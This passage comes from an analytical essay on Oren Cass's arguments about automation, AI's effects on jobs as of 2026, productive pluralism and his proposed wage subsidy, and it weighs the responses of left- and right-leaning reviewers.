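Urmson's forecast has held up better than Cass's summary. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, less than a year and a half after the brief. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. The cars operate only within set areas, and Cass had quoted Waymo's then chief, John Krafcik, as saying that autonomy would always have some constraints. If "fully self-driving" means able to go anywhere a human driver can, Cass may still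 be right, but taxi drivers in those cities already compete with driverless cars.

Trucks fit Cass's argument about tasks better, since a self-driving truck still needs someone to unload it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute similarly argues in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that forecasts of mass displacement deserve "extreme skepticism" if they ignore real-world bottlenecks. Cass imagines that former long-haul drivers will split their day between overseeing a fleet from a control center and unloading trucks, earn more, and get home for dinner. But one person overseeing a fleet does the work of several drivers, so the number of these jobs depends on how much freight grows.

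### His three signs in 2026

In 2018 Cass looked for rising productivity, heavy investment and fewer production workers per manager, and found none of them. Productivity and investment look different now.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth at about 1.3 percent a year for 2013–2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. The slump on which Cass based much of his 2018 argument is over. But growth has only returned to about the 2.1 percent he gives as the average for the second half of the twentieth century, without the surge he said mass automation would cause.

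AI may not be responsible for the recovery. CSIS considers the data too thin to tell. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve paper concluded AI was playing little if any part in the recovery so far, but he expects that to change.

Investment has changed much more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article, and planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Cass can no longer cite weak investment in information technology as evidence against automation. However, most of this money builds the capacity to supply AI, so it is much weaker evidence of how far other companies have reorganized their work around it.

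Comparing beginners with experienced staff is a better test of AI's effects than the ratio of production workers to managers, because software that does office work can replace managers and clerks as well. AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that since 2022 employment growth among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI had lagged 13 percent behind that of their peers in less exposed fields. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs held steady or grew. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, looking at workers of all ages, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. The two results are compatible if AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government survey much smaller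 than Brynjolfsson's payroll data. Small samples make narrow age groups hard to study.

It isn't certain that AI caused the beginners' trouble. Brookings also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. In *AI and Jobs*, the economist who writes as econjared sees weak correlations at best between the use of AI at work and poor hiring or high unemployment. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) is more pessimistic and finds exposed occupations "under some pressure."

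### What AI can do

AI's abilities have grown much faster than any of these figures. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test in which AI agents attempt freelance projects that professionals had done for pay. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

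The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while output per hour in the economy grew at an ordinary rate. Cass would expect this, since he has always distinguished between inventing a technology and getting firms to use it well. Rinehart (2026) similarly said in Senate testimony that AI produces large gains on individual tasks, but that these do not automatically raise measured productivity or wages, because adoption is uneven and firms have to make other investments first.

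But the index also bears on the condition Cass attached to his forecast. An agent that completes a whole project does more than help with part of a job, and the client doesn't have to train a designer or an analyst to work with it. Someone still has to order and check the work, and most projects still fall short. Even so, for work that people do on a computer and deliver as a file, the supply of trained workers limits adoption much less than it did in 2018, though it still matters a great deal on a building site or a hospital ward.

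### What Cass says now

Cass has kept the book's position. His essay *Two Cheers for Automation*, which American Compass published in September 2025, repeats the City Journal reasons almost point by point. He wrote that AI was so far delivering "froth without impact," and that predictions would be most accurate if they assumed it had no effect on anything. Productivity in mid-2025 exactly matched the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from early 2020, before ChatGPT existed. He blamed new graduates' difficulties mostly on colleges and said the trend was at least five years old.

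He also cited a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which programmers expected AI to speed up their work, but it slowed them down. That evidence is now outdated because the study tested tools from early 2025.

Cass also made his concession more definite in the essay. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had proposed 10 percent annual growth as the test of whether AI had surpassed human abilities. Cass agreed that technology might be "a genuine threat to workers" in such an economy, where output would double in just over seven years. He thought such growth very unlikely, and cited economist Tyler Cowen's guess that AI might add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. Raising productivity growth from 1.5 to 1.8 percent shortens its doubling time from 47 years to 39.

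Ten percent is far too high a threshold, judging by Cass's own account of manufacturing. Factories shed workers after 2000, when productivity grew only 3.3 percent a year, because output did not keep up. The same could happen to accountants or programmers at ordinary rates of productivity growth if their customers do not want much more accounting or software.

Cass seemed less certain in American Compass' *What AI Might Mean For Workers*, a discussion published alongside the essay. He recalled that globalization had devastated people who could not adapt quickly enough, and asked whether regulation should ever slow AI for the same reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI had spread in two years as far as the internet had in five. He was wary of using regulation to slow AI because such rules are hard to remove, and he wanted better data first. Matt Sigelman of the Burning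 Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, thought AI could displace many more workers than the internet had, since it is better at replicating what people do. He still opposed slowing it because foreign competitors would not wait.

In February 2026, on the Carnegie podcast *How Economists Failed America* (Bateman and Cass, 2026), Cass called AI a general purpose technology, like electricity, that would have dramatic effects throughout the economy. He said that such technologies make whole classes of work irrelevant but spread slowly, and that whether workers gain depends on trade, immigration and labor policy. He added that AI looks much better for a typical blue-collar worker than for a high-end knowledge worker. His emphasis had changed since 2018, when he mostly defended the prospects of factory workers and drivers against predictions about robots. As late as 2025 he still called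 it an open question whether AI would end the long growth of professional employment.

### How strong is his case?

In an April 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil reduces the debate over AI and jobs to how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how much new work the economy will create. Cass's case is stronger on the second question.

The best current evidence for Cass comes from Johnston and Makridis, reported in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. They compared each local industry with the same industry in other states. Where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher. By the rule behind Cass's widget factory, output per worker was about 3 percent higher, and firms used the gain to expand. History also supports him. In *Will AI take all of our jobs?*, Baker (2026) draws the same lesson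 from the postwar boom. Like Cass, Baker credits much of that era's wage growth to institutions that shared the gains, above all unions.

The case against Cass's forecast is that automation may move faster than he expected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, a forecast quoted in RealClearBooks' *Work Will Always Matter* (2026). Mandel (2025), in *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, was not overly worried about such a sudden loss, and the national figures do not yet show anything like it. But some firms have begun to cut jobs. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that the payments company Block was reducing its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and gave AI tools as the reason.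 Cass would probably be suspicious of Block's motive, since he complains that executives now treat a shrinking payroll as an achievement in itself.

A more moderate forecast is harder for Cass to dismiss. Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, this would add only about 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is unremarkable by Cass's arithmetic. Yet 10 percent of roughly 150 million jobs is 15 million, more than all American factories employ. If the workers displaced are mostly young graduates in a few occupations, they could face the kind of sudden loss that Cass blames on trade with China, while national productivity growth still looks normal.

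## Productive pluralism and its reviewers

Cass thinks that workers who lose a job to a machine or an import would lose most of what the job gave them even if the government fully replaced their pay. He builds the book's policies on that belief. Reviewers on both left and right gave the belief more attention than his account of automation.

### From economic piety to productive pluralism

Cass starts with the metaphor of the economic pie. Policymakers try to make the economy grow, and if some people's slices are too small, the government redistributes part of the gains. In an essay adapted from the book for The American Interest, he calls this view "economic piety" and grants that its policies achieved their goals. Between 1975 and 2015, GDP tripled and spending on programs for lower-income households quadrupled.

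In a talk at the book's launch, which American Compass transcribed, Cass described two New York Times maps showing the share of each county's income that came from government transfers. In 1970, a few places reached 20 or perhaps 30 percent. By 2014, some counties got most of their income from transfers. Cass said that anyone who believes in economic piety should regard the second map as a success, because compensating the losers was always part of the plan.

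Cass complains that economic piety ignores who does the producing. The government can give people money but not the ability to produce, which he thinks matters more to them. He also objects to adding up gains and losses as if a dollar meant the same to everyone, since a small loss may hurt a struggling worker more than a large gain helps someone rich. Some of the damage appears in GDP only much later, when children who grew up around joblessness become less productive adults.

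In *Growth for Whose Sake*, his November 2018 City Journal reply to critics, Cass imagines that the least productive fifth of workers leave the labor force and the most productive fifth double their output. If the first group had produced 5 percent of the total and the second 45 percent, GDP would rise by 40 percent, and taxes on the second group could easily give the former workers more than they used to earn. Cass would still say the country was worse off.

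Cass replaces economic piety with what he calls the Working Hypothesis, which is that long-term prosperity depends mainly on "a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities," and that policy should therefore aim first at creating one. In his view, growth results from a healthy society. The hypothesis combines a causal claim with a recommendation, and the causal claim is hard to test. Someone could agree that work is good for people and still doubt that the labor market matters more to prosperity than scientific progress does.

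Productive pluralism is the goal that follows from the hypothesis. "Productive" covers more than paid employment. Christianity Today (2019) quotes Cass as including pursuits "in the market, the community, or the family," so a parent at home counts. "Pluralism" means that people with different abilities, hometowns and ideas of family life should have a workable way to support themselves and contribute. Cass mocks the advice that everyone should become a welder and move to Houston. In a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's *Oren Cass's "Productive Pluralism"*, he accepts that a math whiz who stays near home may earn less than in Silicon Valley and may not use math at all, but thinks the math whiz should still be able to find a vocation and support a family.

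Productive pluralism could become a promise to give everyone the life they want, a problem Cass called the "astronaut princess challenge" until his editor cut the phrase. His answer is to favor ways of life that have worked before. He argues that something has gone wrong if a man with a high school degree could support a family of four 40 years ago and can't now. Cass does not extend the principle to every silver-mining town. He also uses it to reject single parenthood as a policy aim because, he says, it has never worked anywhere.

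The principle leaves a lot undecided, since an arrangement may have worked only under conditions that no longer exist. In his Law & Liberty review, Greg Weiner asks whether government is any more likely to succeed at preserving old choices than at engineering new ones.

### Why work matters apart from pay

Cass told the launch audience that he is generally skeptical of happiness research, but he trusts studies that follow the same people over time. These find that people return to roughly their earlier level of happiness after most events, including divorce and even permanent disability. Joblessness is the one exception he knows of. People who lose their jobs stay less happy for as long as researchers have followed them.

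In the American Interest essay he adds that unemployment doubles the risk of divorce and fewer marriages form where fewer men work. When parents lose their jobs, their children tend to do worse in school and graduate at lower rates. The book also cites research by David Autor, which Hammond quotes, showing that competition from China reduced marriage and raised the share of children born to single mothers, but only where it hit men's employment. Drawing on Raj Chetty's research, Cass adds that children do better in neighborhoods where the adults work, whatever their own parents do.

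Most of this evidence concerns people who lost jobs in places where others still had them. It is weaker evidence about people who would stop working by choice, or about a society in which fewer people expected to work. An audience member at the launch told Cass that he hadn't worked in 29 years and had been very happy. Cass replied that a huge share of people need clear obligations through which they can earn respect, and that most people say in surveys that they are satisfied with their jobs.

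Cass's argument about towns is more strictly economic. A town has to buy cars, medicine and electricity from elsewhere, so it needs to sell something to the outside world. Economists call goods and services that can be sold elsewhere tradables. "You can't all just serve each other coffee," Cass said. A town that loses its tradable industries ends up, in his phrase, exporting need. He describes depressed regions with shiny new occupational therapy offices, where the local business is caring for people on disability benefits and taxpayers in the rest of the country pay for it.

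### Why he rejects a basic income

Cass regards a universal basic income as the logical endpoint of economic piety, because it maximizes consumption without requiring anyone to work. Some of its supporters present it only as a last resort for a future where machines do most jobs. Cass rejects it even then, for two separate reasons.

Cass thinks the forecast is wrong, for the reasons he gives in his case for gradual automation, but he also thinks a basic income would be harmful whatever machines can do. In his interview with The American Interest, he said that part of the value of a job is that it lets people meet an obligation to their families. If the government takes over that obligation, working no longer fulfills it, and people lose something even if they keep their jobs. If AI did leave too little work, a basic income would keep people fed, but by his reasoning it could not replace the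 value of providing for their families themselves.

Cass wants to change the conditions in which the labor market operates. He describes a market as a mechanism that produces an efficient result from whatever conditions exist. He accepts that result for most goods, since producers of something few people want will make less of it. Workers can't adjust like that. Chemists have long earned far more than cashiers, he says, yet families cannot "shift their production line from cashier to chemist." If employers have little use for a large group of people, he wants the government to ask why, and then to change the demand for their work, their training, the competition they face from abroad, the rules for bargaining with employers, or the taxes on their wages.

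If a new machine left five widget makers without work, Cass would try to make other employers want to hire them, rather than ban the machine or pay the five to stay home.

### The wage subsidy

The most direct way to do that is to pay part of their wages. Cass proposes a target wage, $15 an hour in his example, with the government adding half the difference between the target and what the employer pays. For a market wage w below $15, the hourly subsidy is

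subsidy = ½ × (15 − w)

| Employer pays | Government adds | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $3.50 | $11.50 |
| $9.00 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| $12.00 | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| $15.00 | $0.00 | $15.00 |

The money would appear in each paycheck as a work credit, like a payroll tax in reverse. A full-time worker on $9 an hour would gain about $6,000 a year. Cass prefers this to a higher minimum wage, which also raises low pay but makes low-wage workers more expensive to hire. But when an employer grants a $1 raise, the subsidy falls by 50 cents, so the worker keeps only half of the raise.

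In the essay, Cass estimates the cost at perhaps $200 billion a year. He would take most of the money from the more than $1 trillion that the government spends on programs for lower-income households, much of which he says ignores or discourages work. The Cato Institute reviewer complained that the book did not develop the funding plan. Nicholas Eberstadt, who admired the book, wrote in the Claremont Review of Books that the true cost could be two to four times as high.

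Cass's estimate looks more accurate than Eberstadt's. At $3 an hour, $200 billion would cover about 33 million full-time workers. The economist James K. Galbraith wrote in his *Foreign Affairs* review of the book that a $15 minimum wage would raise pay for some 30 percent of American workers, or about 45 million people. If all of them worked full time and received $3 an hour, the subsidy would cost $270 billion. The actual cost would be lower because many would work fewer hours or already earn more than $9 an hour. Eberstadt's lowest figure, $400 billion, is hard to reach unless employers respond by cutting wages.

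Employers might capture part of Cass's wage subsidy by lowering pay. The economist Suresh Naidu, in the Boston Review, cites research on the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers through the tax system. He says the findings are still in flux but suggest that employers capture roughly 30 cents of each dollar of the credit paid to low-skilled single mothers, because the credit draws more people into work, which lowers wages. If employers captured the same share of Cass's subsidy, a $9 job would pay about $7.94 from the employer and $3.53 from the government. The worker would get $11.47 instead of $12, and the program would cost 18 percent more per hour.

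Responding to people who call the subsidy a handout to employers, Cass told The American Interest that food stamps are technically a subsidy to grocery stores and Medicaid is one to doctors. He added that building a profitable business on unskilled labor is very hard, and that almost none of the business students he asks plan to try it. This is a reasonable defense of paying employers something, but it leaves open how much of the money they would keep. On Naidu's figures, workers would still get most of it.

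### Does the subsidy fit the theory?

Samuel Hammond, then at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, accepted Cass's argument about automation and liked much of his diagnosis, but thought "the wheels come off" with the wage subsidy. He supported expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, but pointed out that it is a $72 billion cash transfer to low-income households, which makes it about as pure an example of growing the economy and redistributing the gains as America has. He also argued that paying employers to use cheap labor would expand low-productivity service work and hold back the industrial revival Cass wants.

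Cass can answer the first charge. A basic income pays people whether or not they work, while his subsidy pays only for hours worked for an employer. That difference matters if the harm comes from not having a job.

The second is harder to dismiss, and Cass's own arguments strengthen it. A barista whose paycheck includes a federal subsidy of $3 an hour is working, but the town still pays for its cars and medicine partly with federal money, which is what Cass means by exporting need. Cass also holds that rising productivity is the only lasting source of higher wages, yet an employer who can hire people more cheaply has less reason to buy machines or train staff. Galbraith similarly says that lower labor costs might slow the adoption of new technology. Cass relies on his trade, training and regulatory policies to raise productivity, so the subsidy makes most sense as a supplement to them.

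Hammond also thinks the case against a basic income is weak. He says research on income supports finds a negligible effect on the total amount people work. He adds that many workers displaced by Chinese imports went onto disability benefits because unemployment insurance was poorly funded, and that a temporary basic income might have served them better. Cass's evidence doesn't refute this, because it concerns the harm of losing a job, and someone who receives a basic income can keep working. Cass worries that attitudes to work would change over a generation. Studies of existing programs can't rule that out, but he has little direct evidence for it.

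### Consumers, growth and who pays

Free-market reviewers objected to the theory itself. Several quoted Adam Smith's maxim that consumption is the sole purpose of production, which Cass rejects early in the book. The Cato reviewer asked whether hospitals should exist for doctors or patients, and schools for teachers or students, and argued that if consumers should come first in each industry, they must also come first in the whole economy. In *Eager to Protect the Past, Oren Cass Would Harm Every Worker* (RealClearMarkets), Allan Golombek accused Cass of wanting to protect the jobs of the past and asked whether readers would give up smartphones to save telephone operators.

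Golombek's criticism doesn't apply to Cass, who welcomes labor-saving technology and complains that productivity is growing too slowly. The hospital example is better, but Cass argues that people need to be able to do useful work for someone, not that hospitals should serve their staff. That need is compatible with serving patients well. The Cato objection is stronger against his trade policy, which would favor some industries at the expense of their customers.

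The argument over growth was partly a misunderstanding. RealClearPolicy's *The Right Is Wrong to Lose Faith in Economic Growth* (2018) placed Cass among conservatives who, like Donald Trump's former adviser Stephen Bannon, play down its importance. Pethokoukis and his American Enterprise Institute colleague Michael Strain made similar criticisms of the book. Cass replied in City Journal that he considers growth necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody disputes that it raises living standards. At the launch he compared GDP to the targets he had seen companies set when he was a management consultant. If bonuses depend on this year's profit margin, he said, managers will deliver the margin, sometimes in ways that leave the company much worse off.

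The two sides disagree about policies that would raise total output but eliminate less-skilled workers' jobs. Peter Suderman focuses on this tradeoff in Reason's *The Government Can't—and Won't—Give Meaning to Your Life*. He quotes Cass as saying that if Americans want more well-paying blue-collar jobs, "we can just buy them," and replies that other people would have to pay, including families whose groceries would cost more. Cass openly admits this and says the sacrifices should fall mainly on the college-educated winners of the modern economy. A subsidy funded by taxes on high earners would do that, but trade and immigration limits that raise prices would also hurt the low-wage households he wants to help.

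Suderman's larger objection is that no government can give people a purpose. He is right, but Cass claims less than that. Cass wants a labor market in which people can find work, and he leaves the search for meaning to them.

Other critics doubted that workers were doing as badly as Cass claimed. Scott Winship agreed with most of Cass's policies but questioned his diagnosis in National Review, and Cass replied there shortly afterward (2018). In the standard data, median earnings of high school graduates fell 15 percent between 1979 and 2017. Winship adjusted for inflation differently, added benefits and made other corrections. Cass accepted each correction as valid, but noted that they all moved the result in the same direction and that, even with them, the median man's compensation rose only 10 percent in about 40 years, while GDP per person more than doubled. Winship's corrections make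 the crisis look milder, but they don't address Cass's claim that work matters more than consumption.

### Bargaining power

Naidu agrees with more of the theory than the free-market reviewers do. He accepts that a job can benefit families and towns in ways its wage doesn't reflect, which is a standard economic reason for a subsidy. But he thinks Cass misunderstands why factory jobs were good. Naidu writes that before the labor law of the 1930s, they were terrible and badly paid, and workers came and went so fast that the populations of whole towns turned over. He says unions made them good jobs by threatening employers' profits.

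Cass would let workers form cooperatives that bargain with employers but can't compel anyone to pay dues. Naidu asks why a hostile employer would negotiate with one, since Cass says nothing about strikes. Cass does offer employers an incentive by letting a firm and its organized workers agree to depart from federal employment rules. In his example, retail staff accept lower overtime pay in return for schedules set two weeks ahead. But workers with no means of pressure can only trade away protections they already have. If Naidu is right about the history, bringing factories back would not by itself restore the kind of job that supported a family.

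Galbraith goes further and denies that there is a labor market at all. He argues that employment follows production and production follows spending, so making workers cheaper creates no jobs. The claim that employment follows production is close to Cass's account of manufacturing, in which jobs disappeared because output stalled. Galbraith's conclusion about cheaper workers would undermine the subsidy completely, but it is an extreme position, and Naidu assumes that wages respond to supply and demand when he estimates what employers would capture. Galbraith proposes a federal job guarantee and stronger unions. Like Cass, he rejects a basic income as contrary to the American work ethic.

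Galbraith also wrote that the nearest precedent for the society Cass imagines was the Jim Crow South. In *A Future That Works*, his reply in *Foreign Affairs*, Cass called the comparison absurd. He defended his plan for separate college and career tracks in schools, and said the book acknowledges that disadvantaged students would fill a disproportionate share of the career track.

### The sympathetic reviewers

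The book's admirers mostly praised its openness about the downsides of its proposals. Brian Dijkema, in Comment, found it refreshing that Cass presents his case as a political judgment about trade-offs rather than a scientific finding. He also liked the idea that growth depends on "social endowments" such as stable families, which policy can exhaust as bad farming exhausts soil. Daniel Kishi, in *Up From Consumerism* for The American Conservative, welcomed a coherent program for discontent that had mostly produced polemics, and called it a necessary first step. Michael Rosen wrote in the Claremont Review of Books that Cass had given the pro-worker tradition an intellectual foundation it lacked outside the far left, though he thought Cass overrated policymakers' ability to fine-tune labor markets. On his website, Cass quotes Jason Furman, Barack Obama's former chief economist, as saying the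 book changed his mind on some issues.

Eberstadt praised the book but seriously doubted its diagnosis. He wrote that close to seven million men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work, and that the number had barely changed since 2011. Yet job openings had risen by five million since 2009, and many didn't require a degree. He suspected that the main obstacles were the workers' own circumstances, including drug use, disability and criminal records. By his account, about one in eight adult men had a criminal record. A subsidy might draw some of these men back by making jobs more attractive, but it won't make employers overlook a felony conviction.

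Dijkema raises the hardest question for productive pluralism, which is what policy should do when a parent has to choose between family and paid work, since Cass counts both as productive. Dijkema says the book gives no basis for deciding. Hammond had noticed a practical version of the same gap. Cass says he wants more households to be able to live on one income, but his case against a basic income does not consider that a child allowance paid to every family with children would help them do so. Cass later defended a relatively generous benefit for lower-income households, but still opposed paying cash regardless of work. His wage subsidy would help a couple with one parent in a low-paid job and the other at home. But a single parent who left a $9 job to look after a child would lose the $3 subsidy along with the wage, even though Cass's definition counts raising the child as productive work.
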